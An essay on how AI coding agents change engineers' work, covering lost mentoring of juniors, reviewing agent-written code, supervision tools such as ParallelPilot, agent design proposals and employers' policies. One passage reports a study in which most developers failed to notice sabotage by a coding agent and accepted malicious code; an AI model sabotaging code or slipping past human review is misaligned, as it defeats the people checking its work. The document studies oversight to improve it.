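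In LeadDev's *AI Impact Report 2025*, a survey of 883 people, most of whom lead or manage engineers, 38% agreed that AI tools had reduced the direct mentoring juniors get from seniors, and 28% disagreed. These are opinions from before agents were common, and none of these studies counted hours of mentoring before and after. The wider effect on teams is also uncertain. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) suggests that people may have less need to consult colleagues, but says it is unclear whether AI makes teams' existing social problems better or worse.

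### Who gets the small tasks

Agents may also take the work that juniors used to learn on. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers in South Korea and eight students and recent graduates. The seniors said AI let them handle many tasks they would once have passed to a junior. One start-up founder had let many juniors go in late 2025 with "no impact whatsoever" on the company's productivity. The founder couldn't think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (roughly $70).

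A senior at a large company disagreed, saying that what juniors there do and learn "hasn't really changed much". Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect juniors at large companies, but acknowledge that they can't confirm this with their sample. The six seniors came from the researchers' own networks, and nobody tracked who did which tasks. The interviews make it plausible that agents take over juniors' work, but don't show how often.

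The founder also said nobody had solved the "serious problem" of who will become the next senior. A company can save money by giving small tasks to agents and hiring experienced people from elsewhere. If every company does this, there will eventually be fewer experienced people to hire.

### Reviewing code with nobody behind it

The payroll programmer can tell what a graduate has misunderstood from the mistakes in their code, but not from the mistakes in code an agent wrote. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts in which developers discussed "AI slop", low-quality AI-generated material that is usually produced in bulk. One developer wrote that they could find "pieces of brilliance" that showed deep understanding even in a person's bad code, "but with AI slop there is nothing".

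Another complained about colleagues who submit AI-written code without evaluating it and leave the reviewer to work out the next prompt. The reviewer may write a careful explanation, but the colleague pastes it into the AI and learns nothing, which is probably worse for someone who enjoys teaching than having no junior.

Baltes and colleagues searched for the exact phrase "AI slop", so they mostly found people who were already annoyed. The posts also date from September 2025 or earlier, and agents now write better code. Better code doesn't solve this problem, though, because a flawless fix written by an agent shows the programmer even less of what the graduate understands than a bad one would.

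This has already caused trouble in Google Summer of Code, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors from open-source software projects. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) read the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. One mentor chose an applicant with a convincing proposal, then discovered they couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer.

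Mentors responded by checking more, which left less time for teaching. Some described fatigue, and one organisation left the programme because it couldn't cope with the extra work. Some of each year's newcomers normally come back as mentors, so when a mentor quits, the programme may also lose future mentors that person would have trained. But these mentors are mostly volunteers working online with people they have just met, whereas the payroll programmer would find out much sooner that a colleague at the next desk couldn't use Git. The researchers also didn't interview any newcomers, who might have described things differently.

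Some mentors get around the problem by asking newcomers to explain their code. One asks, "Why did you choose to do it this way" and then asks how they checked it. The answers show whether the newcomer understands the code, and explaining it helps them learn.

Juniors' prompts may also show how they think. Feng and colleagues gave five senior engineers the prompts that juniors had written while fixing bugs with a coding agent. One senior inferred from a question that a junior felt overwhelmed by the code. Another noticed a junior asking for fix after fix without reading the results. The seniors disagreed about whether reading prompts should be a normal part of review, and one compared it to questioning people about what they had looked up on Stack Overflow. A junior who expects a senior to read every prompt may stop asking the agent basic questions.

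### Fewer juniors to mentor

The payroll company can't mentor a graduate it never hires. Yu and Moon cite a 25% fall in entry-level job postings at the 15 largest US technology companies between 2023 and 2024. They also note that the job market for young people in AI-exposed occupations began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably explain part of the fall, and these figures don't show how much of it is due to AI.

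Surveys of employers mostly measure expectations, which could be wrong. In LeadDev's 2025 survey, 54% of respondents thought that AI coding tools would reduce junior hiring in the long run. But only 18% expected fewer juniors at their own organisations in the next 12 months, while 24% expected more. In LeadDev's *Engineering Leadership Report 2026*, 84% of 600 engineering leaders believed that AI would make it harder for juniors to enter the profession and grow in it. None of these sources followed senior engineers whose teams had stopped hiring juniors, so they provide no direct evidence of how the change affects those engineers' job satisfaction.

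### Mentoring an agent

The payroll programmer could try to mentor the agents instead. Suppose an agent rounds overtime every week, but the company rounds it after every shift. Depending on how the programmer corrects this, the correction can last an hour, months, or as long as people use the model.

The quickest way to correct an agent is to tell it during the session. The model reads the conversation so far before each reply, so it can apply the correction until the session ends. A new session normally starts without it. An Anthropic engineer described a "cold start problem" in which Claude starts without the engineer's knowledge of their team's code, and explaining it can take longer than doing the task by hand.

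The programmer can also save the rule in a file that agents read at the start of each session. Feng and colleagues mention that many software projects now include one, often called AGENTS.md. Next month the agent rounds overtime correctly, and so do the agents of every colleague whose project includes the file. The model hasn't changed, so if someone deletes the file, the mistake may come back. Some agents are designed to save notes like this themselves.

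Retraining changes the model by adjusting the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The company that makes the model usually does this, using a huge set of examples. The programmer's correction might or might not be among them, and the programmer would probably have no way to find out.

So one person's guidance can improve an agent's work for a long time, which critics sometimes overlook when they complain that each session starts fresh. But guiding an agent lacks much of what makes mentoring rewarding. In three years, the graduate might rightly disagree with the programmer about overtime, teach the next graduate, or recommend the programmer for a job at another company. An agent may write "thank you", but it has no career, as Graham Lee pointed out, and a newer model will probably have replaced it by then.

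Engineers seem to see the difference this way too. Participants in *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) described learning to communicate as part of a junior's development, but expected agents simply to follow the team's standards. When an agent produced something strategic, they credited a well-written prompt. Someone who gets excellent work from an agent can take pride in their own skill, but not in another person's progress.

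People who mainly enjoy explaining things may not mind. One Anthropic employee enjoyed going back and forth with Claude more than with people, because they could give Claude pickier feedback. If the programmer's file saves ten colleagues from the same mistake, some of them may be grateful.

### When routine questions go to the agent

Agents may take over only the part of mentoring that hardly anyone valued. Few engineers, senior or junior, enjoy going over where a file is for the third time. An Anthropic employee said Claude had cut their dependence on their team by 80%, but that the last 20% was "crucial" and they still went to colleagues for it. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers likewise saved complex decisions and questions that depend on context for their colleagues. An intern whom Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed felt that asking AI about the basics freed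 up more experienced people's time and energy.

Two of the juniors interviewed by Feng and colleagues said AI saved them time that they could spend talking to coworkers about design and other questions with no right answer. If this is common, agents could improve mentoring for both mentors and juniors.

It depends on what happens to the time saved. Suppose the graduate asks the programmer 20 questions a week, of which 16 are routine and take 5 minutes each, and four are hard and take 20 minutes each. (These numbers are invented.)

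| What happens | Routine questions | Hard questions | Total with the programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 80 min | 80 min | 160 min |
| Agent takes the routine ones, and the programmer keeps the time for the graduate | 0 min | 160 min | 160 min |
| Agent takes the routine ones, and the employer fills the time with other work | 0 min | 80 min | 80 min |

In the second row, the graduate gets 40 minutes on each hard question, which is much better mentoring than before. In the third, the graduate gets the same help with hard questions as before, but sees the programmer half as much. Time saved by AI often fills up with more work, so the third row seems more likely unless the employer protects that time.

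Even the second row depends on the graduate being able to tell which questions are hard. A student in Yu and Moon's study said, "I don't know what I don't know". The graduate might ask the agent where the code stores the overtime threshold, which sounds routine, without realising that every client has a different one. A good agent may clear this up, but the programmer won't find out that the graduate was confused. Small questions may also help two people get to know each other. A graduate who has never asked the programmer anything may find it harder to admit that they are struggling, though none of these studies tested that.

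The reply also depends on juniors learning the routine things properly from an agent, which people disagree about. In LeadDev's 2025 survey, 27% thought AI would make it easier for juniors to learn new skills, while 38% thought it would make it harder because juniors would have fewer opportunities for hands-on experience. One of Yu and Moon's students got the same grade in two similar courses, but felt they had learned much more in the one where they hadn't relied on ChatGPT. In the study by Feng and colleagues, ten juniors worked on unfamiliar code with a coding agent. Five fixed all three bugs within half an hour, yet half of the ten rated their understanding of the code at 2 out of 5. The study had no comparison group without AI, and half an hour is too short to understand a new system, so the results don't prove that the agent hindered their understanding. But they do show that a junior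 can finish a task before understanding the code, and a senior who sees only the finished task could easily think the junior is learning fast.

The payroll company could have the graduate fix the rounding error, even though an agent would fix it sooner. The graduate could use an agent for the routine questions, then spend half an hour explaining the fix to the programmer. The company would lose an afternoon, but the programmer would have a reason to mention the graduate when a bigger project comes up.

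## What agent design can and cannot change

The payroll company decides whether the graduate or an agent fixes the rounding error. The company that makes the agent decides other things, such as when the agent stops to ask a question, how much it shows the programmer and how easy its work is to undo. Some of these choices could make supervising agents a better job. Researchers have proposed many such designs but tested few of them:

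| What workers lose | Design that might help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Agents confirm the goal, ask permission according to risk, preview effects and let people undo changes | Proposals |
| Attention | One screen shows each agent's progress and which agents need an answer | One small experiment |
| Attention | Agents save up minor questions and ask them together | Proposal |
| Craft practice | Workers plan the work or keep chosen parts for themselves | One experiment on short stories, otherwise proposals |
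| Craft practice | Agents show their reasoning so that workers learn from it | Proposal |
| Mentoring rewards | Agents keep corrections from one session to the next | Already in use, with no measured effect on mentoring |

### Keeping control of what agents do

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% asked for reliability, such as agents that get the work right and check it themselves. But 59% asked for at least one of three other things: agents that show what they do and why (35%), limits on what agents may do (34%), and ways to contain or undo mistakes (19%). One developer would give an agent much more freedom if it could hardly cause "a large, silent failure".

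When developers instead named the one thing they would fix or add, 60% of the 97 answers still concerned reliability, but only 13% concerned observability and 11% limits. The last two shares are low partly because developers could name only one change. Developers may also think about observability and limits mainly when they imagine leaving an agent to work alone, which is when a supervisor has the least control.

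Wu and colleagues propose four designs but have not tested any of them. In one, the agent confirms the goal before it starts. The payroll agent might write, "I will change how overtime is rounded for hourly staff only. Is that right?" Misunderstood tasks are the most common reason developers step in, and 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. This adds another interruption, which is unnecessary if the instructions were already clear.

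Another proposal is to match permissions to risk. Many agents apply one set of permissions to a whole session or project. The payroll agent could instead run tests freely, ask before deleting files, and have no access to employees' bank details. The programmer would then get fewer requests and might read each one more carefully.

The agent could also preview what an action will change. Some indirect evidence supports this. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four risky kinds of action, including destructive commands, without careful review, though they may simply be more careful people. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that previews might make developers more confident without improving their decisions. Agents could also keep a record of their actions, but this helps only if someone reads it, and only 20% of the developers logged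 or audited what their agents did.

The last proposal is to save versions that the programmer can return to, so that mistakes can be undone. This seems the most useful of the four for someone who worries about blame, because it doesn't depend on spotting every problem before approving the work. It works well for code but less well for emails already sent to clients or wages already paid.

Makers of agents could also avoid giving them human names and job titles, since Wiles and colleagues found evidence that presenting an AI as staff weakened checking in some organisations.

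### Keeping track of several agents

The best test of a design for supervising agents is in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Microsoft and Columbia University, first interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, typically three. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the agents hard work. They missed agents' questions, and one had forgotten what they told an agent to do by the time they returned to it. Many had made their own remedies, such as files of notes or screens arranged to keep every agent in view.

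ParallelPilot does these things for them. It runs alongside ordinary coding agents and has three parts:

- A planning screen finds tasks that depend on each other or would change the same file. It then proposes which agent should do what, and in what order, and the developer can revise the plan.
- A logger saves each session in full, along with a medium-length summary and a one-line summary. Agents can use the medium-length one in later sessions.
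- A dashboard shows which tasks are running, finished or waiting for the developer. If an agent needs an answer, its card turns yellow and blinks.

The design draws on research into how people supervise machines, and resembles how managers divide up work and follow its progress. Six participants in the interviews and later experiment compared supervising agents to managing people. A senior engineering manager used short progress updates from junior staff to judge whether they were approaching a problem sensibly, and did the same with agents. Long and colleagues think people could learn such techniques through training as well as software. They warn that the comparison may not hold for relationships, mutual accountability and professional development, which are most of what makes mentoring rewarding.

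For the experiment, 16 developers worked on two small apps, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot for the other. The researchers varied the order. Each app had six tasks and a limit of 20 minutes. In both conditions people could run several agents and make their own plans and notes. These were the average results, with the last four measures on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
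|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with ParallelPilot, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their current setup. But the differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, and so could the differences in trust in the agents' output and confidence in delegating. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a real improvement in control, but any such improvement was probably much smaller than the improvement in noticing.

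ParallelPilot seems to have helped with attention more than control. A yellow card shows the payroll programmer that an agent is waiting, but not that another agent, which seems to be working well, has got the overtime rules wrong. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made agents' output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it. They also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted malicious code, so drawing attention to a problem may not be enough.

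The summaries may even have made people less familiar with the work. Some participants said that checking each session themselves had helped them remember what the agents were doing. One participant described "giving up my internal representation" when using ParallelPilot, and another reported "not thinking as hard". Long and colleagues recommend giving people a quick way back from a summary to the code and the reasons behind it. They also suggest setting the level of detail for each task, since a change to a database's structure deserves more attention than a corrected typo.

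The 63% figure is weak evidence about a normal working day. Participants did not have to review or merge the code, although understanding unfamiliar code was the supervision task that Wu's developers most often found very demanding. They also worked at the company whose researchers were testing the tool, which may have made their ratings more positive. Before using ParallelPilot, they watched a five-minute video about supervising several agents. Six of the eight who used the tool first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, for example by asking which tasks would change the same file. A short lesson might therefore provide some of the benefit.

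ParallelPilot shows people when an agent needs them, but doesn't reduce the number of interruptions. Agents could do that by saving up minor questions. Suppose the payroll programmer gets 12 a day. Each takes one minute to answer, and after each interruption the programmer needs three minutes to get back to the previous task. The questions take 48 minutes a day if they arrive separately, but 24 if they arrive in four groups of three. However, agents have to wait or guess in the meantime. A wrong guess about a column heading does little harm, but one about who qualifies for overtime could waste an afternoon. Grouping suits questions better than permission requests, because people may approve a list of ten commands without reading them all.

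### Craft and mentoring

Designers who want to protect craft practice need to know which tasks people want to keep. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 860 Microsoft developers in July 2025, before agents were common. About 97% said that coding fitted their interests or professional identity, compared with 70% for mentoring and 31% for writing documentation. The more a task fitted, the less open developers were to AI support with it, but they also used AI more for such tasks, perhaps because it helped them do work they cared about.

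In their written answers, developers wanted AI to help with routine code, tests, documentation and maintaining live systems. Many wanted to make the final decisions themselves. One wouldn't hand over the last review of a change because "my approval puts my name on it". Another didn't want AI to write code at all, since "That's the part I enjoy". Developers especially resisted using AI for mentoring. They said mentoring depends on relationships, and one pointed out that "Mentoring teaches the mentor as well". Choudhuri and colleagues don't report how many people gave each reason, so these answers are better evidence of what developers value than of how common each view is.

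They recommend that AI tools suggest changes by default instead of making them, present changes in groups with reasons, and show the steps in their reasoning so that developers learn. The payroll programmer could learn from an explanation that holiday pay uses the same calculation as overtime, which they might otherwise miss. But reading about how someone else found a bug may preserve some of the programmer's knowledge without giving back the satisfaction of finding it.

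Ranjit and colleagues, who found that AI could take over many tasks people enjoy, make more detailed proposals. A writing tool could ask for the worker's two or three main ideas before drafting. Workers could turn AI on or off for each stage of a project, and accept or reject a single sentence or section instead of the whole draft. They could also mark a stage "I want to do this part myself", after which the AI would offer only suggestions or feedback. The payroll programmer might mark the search for the cause of the rounding error this way and leave the tests to an agent.

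Nobody has tested these proposals as a set. The closest evidence is Hosanagar and Ahn's story-writing experiment, in which students who planned a story and let ChatGPT draft it expressed about as much pride as students who shared every stage with it. That supports asking for people's ideas first, but it doesn't show whether they would use a "do it myself" button or what would happen to their skills. Programmers can already keep a task by not giving it to an agent, and 51% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they worked without one when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A button would add little for them, but it might help someone whose employer expects agents to do everything by default.

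For work that depends on relationships, Ranjit and colleagues suggest keeping AI in the background. It could prepare a summary before a meeting or take notes during one, but it wouldn't speak for the worker. For example, an agent could summarise what the graduate had tried before they met the programmer, so the two could spend the half hour discussing why it hadn't worked. The graduate should be able to decide what the summary includes, or they may stop asking the agent basic questions.

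ParallelPilot's saved summaries let agents keep corrections across sessions. This would help the 25% of developers in Wu's study who often lost progress when an agent unexpectedly lost its context, but it doesn't bring back the rewards of mentoring a person.

### One large change under two designs

Suppose the payroll company has to start paying a higher overtime rate for night work next month. The change will involve about 1,200 lines of code in 30 files. (The details here are invented.)

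With a minimal design, the programmer describes the change in three sentences and the agent starts. Over the next hour and a half it asks for permission 25 times. The programmer is busy with two other agents and, after the first few requests, allows the rest without reading them closely, including one to update the stored records of 3,200 employees. The agent delivers all 1,200 lines and reports that the tests pass. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, so reading the change would take between half an hour and an hour. The programmer reads the files that look important and approves the change. They don't notice that the agent has applied the night rate to every hour of any shift that starts after 10 p.m., including hours worked after sunrise.

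With a check-in design, the agent first asks whether the night rate depends on when a shift starts or on which hours someone works. The programmer doesn't know and asks finance. The programmer then writes the 40-line rule, because it is the interesting part, and leaves the forms, reports and tests to the agent. The agent runs tests without asking, but before it updates the employee records, it stops and shows ten of them before and after the change. One looks wrong, so the programmer rejects the update. The agent delivers the finished work in six groups, each with a reason and a saved version to return to.

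| | Minimal design | Check-in design |
|---|---|---|
| What the programmer decides | Whether to accept the finished change | What the rule means, which part to write, whether to update the records and whether to accept each group |
| What the programmer understands | The files they happened to read | The rule and how the rest of the change uses it |
| What the programmer answers for | The whole change | The whole change |

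The last row is the same because the programmer's name is on the approval under every design. The check-in design makes that responsibility fairer by giving the programmer a much better chance of catching the mistake. It could also make things worse for a programmer who has no time to use it. If the preview showed a wrong record and the programmer clicked past it at ten to five, the employer can say that the warning was on the screen. If the employer buys the better agent but doesn't reduce the workload, it gets better evidence against the programmer without giving them much more control.

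The check-in design also takes longer. The programmer might spend three hours on the change, including talking to finance and writing code themselves, compared with one hour under the minimal design. The check-in design may save time overall if it prevents a month of wrong payslips, but the programmer needs the three hours up front.

### Why employers may matter more

Employers choose the tools, set the workload and make the rules, so they can waste a good design or make up for some of the faults of a poor one. The closest look at this is the study by Alami and colleagues, who interviewed 21 people at a 1,200-employee Danish software company. The company makes systems for areas such as public health and taxation, where mistakes can have legal or safety consequences. It began introducing AI in January 2025, dropped GitHub Copilot after three months because of complaints about quality, and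 moved to Claude. The researchers found five psychological burdens, which were anxiety about accountability, a disrupted professional identity, a loss of meaning, extra mental effort (mainly from checking AI output), and distress about which skills and ways of working would last.

All ten software engineers mentioned at least four of these five drawbacks, and seven also mentioned the extra mental effort. None of the five senior managers mentioned that effort, a disrupted professional identity or a loss of meaning. If other companies are similar, the people who plan AI adoption may not notice some of its main drawbacks in their own work.

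An architect described Claude as "a developer in my back pocket" but complained of being "just a prompt monkey". A better agent might have seemed even more like a developer on hand without easing that complaint. Alami and colleagues think that problems like this one come from AI taking over work that people identify with, and that better management can support staff through them but can't prevent them entirely.

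The company made matters worse in two ways. It didn't force anyone to use AI, but it wanted staff to reach the upper levels of the scale on which they rated their own use. The top level meant running agents. A test manager thought everyone was "motivated to use AI by fear" because of news reports that people elsewhere were losing their jobs. The company was also still writing its full AI policy a year after it started. One project manager had heard colleagues say, "I don't know what I'm allowed to do, so I don't do anything". Excellent permission settings in an agent wouldn't have solved that problem, because someone at the company still had to decide what the settings should be.

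The study by Alami and colleagues covered one company and had no comparison with a similar company that applied less pressure, so it can't show how much of the distress the pressure caused. Nineteen of the 21 participants had at least ten years in the industry, and people who learned to program with AI may feel less attached to writing code by hand. But the recommendations to employers don't depend on the exact size of the effect. Alami and colleagues suggest that employers make the rules clear, keep the company's hopes for AI separate from how it measures individuals, and recognise verification as legitimate work.

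If the payroll company counted verification as work, it would include time for it when planning a change. It would also count an afternoon a programmer spent finding out why an agent's change was wrong, and rejecting it, as useful work. Under a target that counts only approved changes, the programmer gets no credit for that afternoon and is rewarded for approving the change. One engineer at the Danish company said that using AI would be "a lot faster" if they weren't responsible for the code. Managers who expect that speed are in effect asking for unchecked work.

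Even an employer that counts verification as work may set higher targets that use up the time a better agent saves. Workers may also fill that time themselves. In the ParallelPilot experiment, people ran about one more agent at once when supervision became easier. They still reported less effort, but no boss had set them a higher target. In the earlier interviews, a developer running five or six agents said that waiting for a program to compile used to give people a break. Now the developer was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". An engineer at the Danish company said that because people can do more with AI, they feel they need to. Some of the pressure therefore comes from workers themselves, and an employer might have to discourage it as well as avoid adding to it.

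Choudhuri and colleagues leave open whether AI creates time for more meaningful work or mainly increases output. They advise leaders to track developers' satisfaction and confidence alongside output, and to redesign jobs deliberately instead of assuming that the time saved will go to more meaningful work. Ranjit and colleagues argue that workers should also have a say in which tasks a company considers automating. One way is to give worker or union representatives access to information about how AI systems assign and evaluate work. Another is to bargain over AI collectively, as the screenwriters did.

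Makers of agents can still do some things that employers can't. An employer can give the programmer all week to review a change, but if the agent doesn't record why it chose a rule, the programmer may spend much of that week guessing. Default settings also affect companies whose managers have never thought about how to supervise agents. No study has compared similar teams using the same agents with different workloads, or different agents with the same workload, so the claim that employers matter more is unproven. It is plausible mainly because most of the promising designs require people to spend time reading, answering or doing part of the work themselves, and employers control that time.

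### Pay, title and other losses that design doesn't reach

None of these designs raises the programmer's pay or gives them a title or a path to promotion. Better design could make the job calmer but also lower its pay. If previews and clear explanations let someone in the payroll department check an overtime change safely, the company has less reason to pay for a programmer's expertise.

Design also can't make the company hire a graduate, and without one, the programmer has nobody to mentor, however well the agents remember corrections. The employer also decides whom to reprimand when overtime pay comes out wrong. A record of the agent's actions could show that the programmer had six minutes to approve 1,200 lines, but the employer chooses whether to treat that as the programmer's failure or its own. The employer could also give the programmer a manager's pay and title without changing the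 agents.
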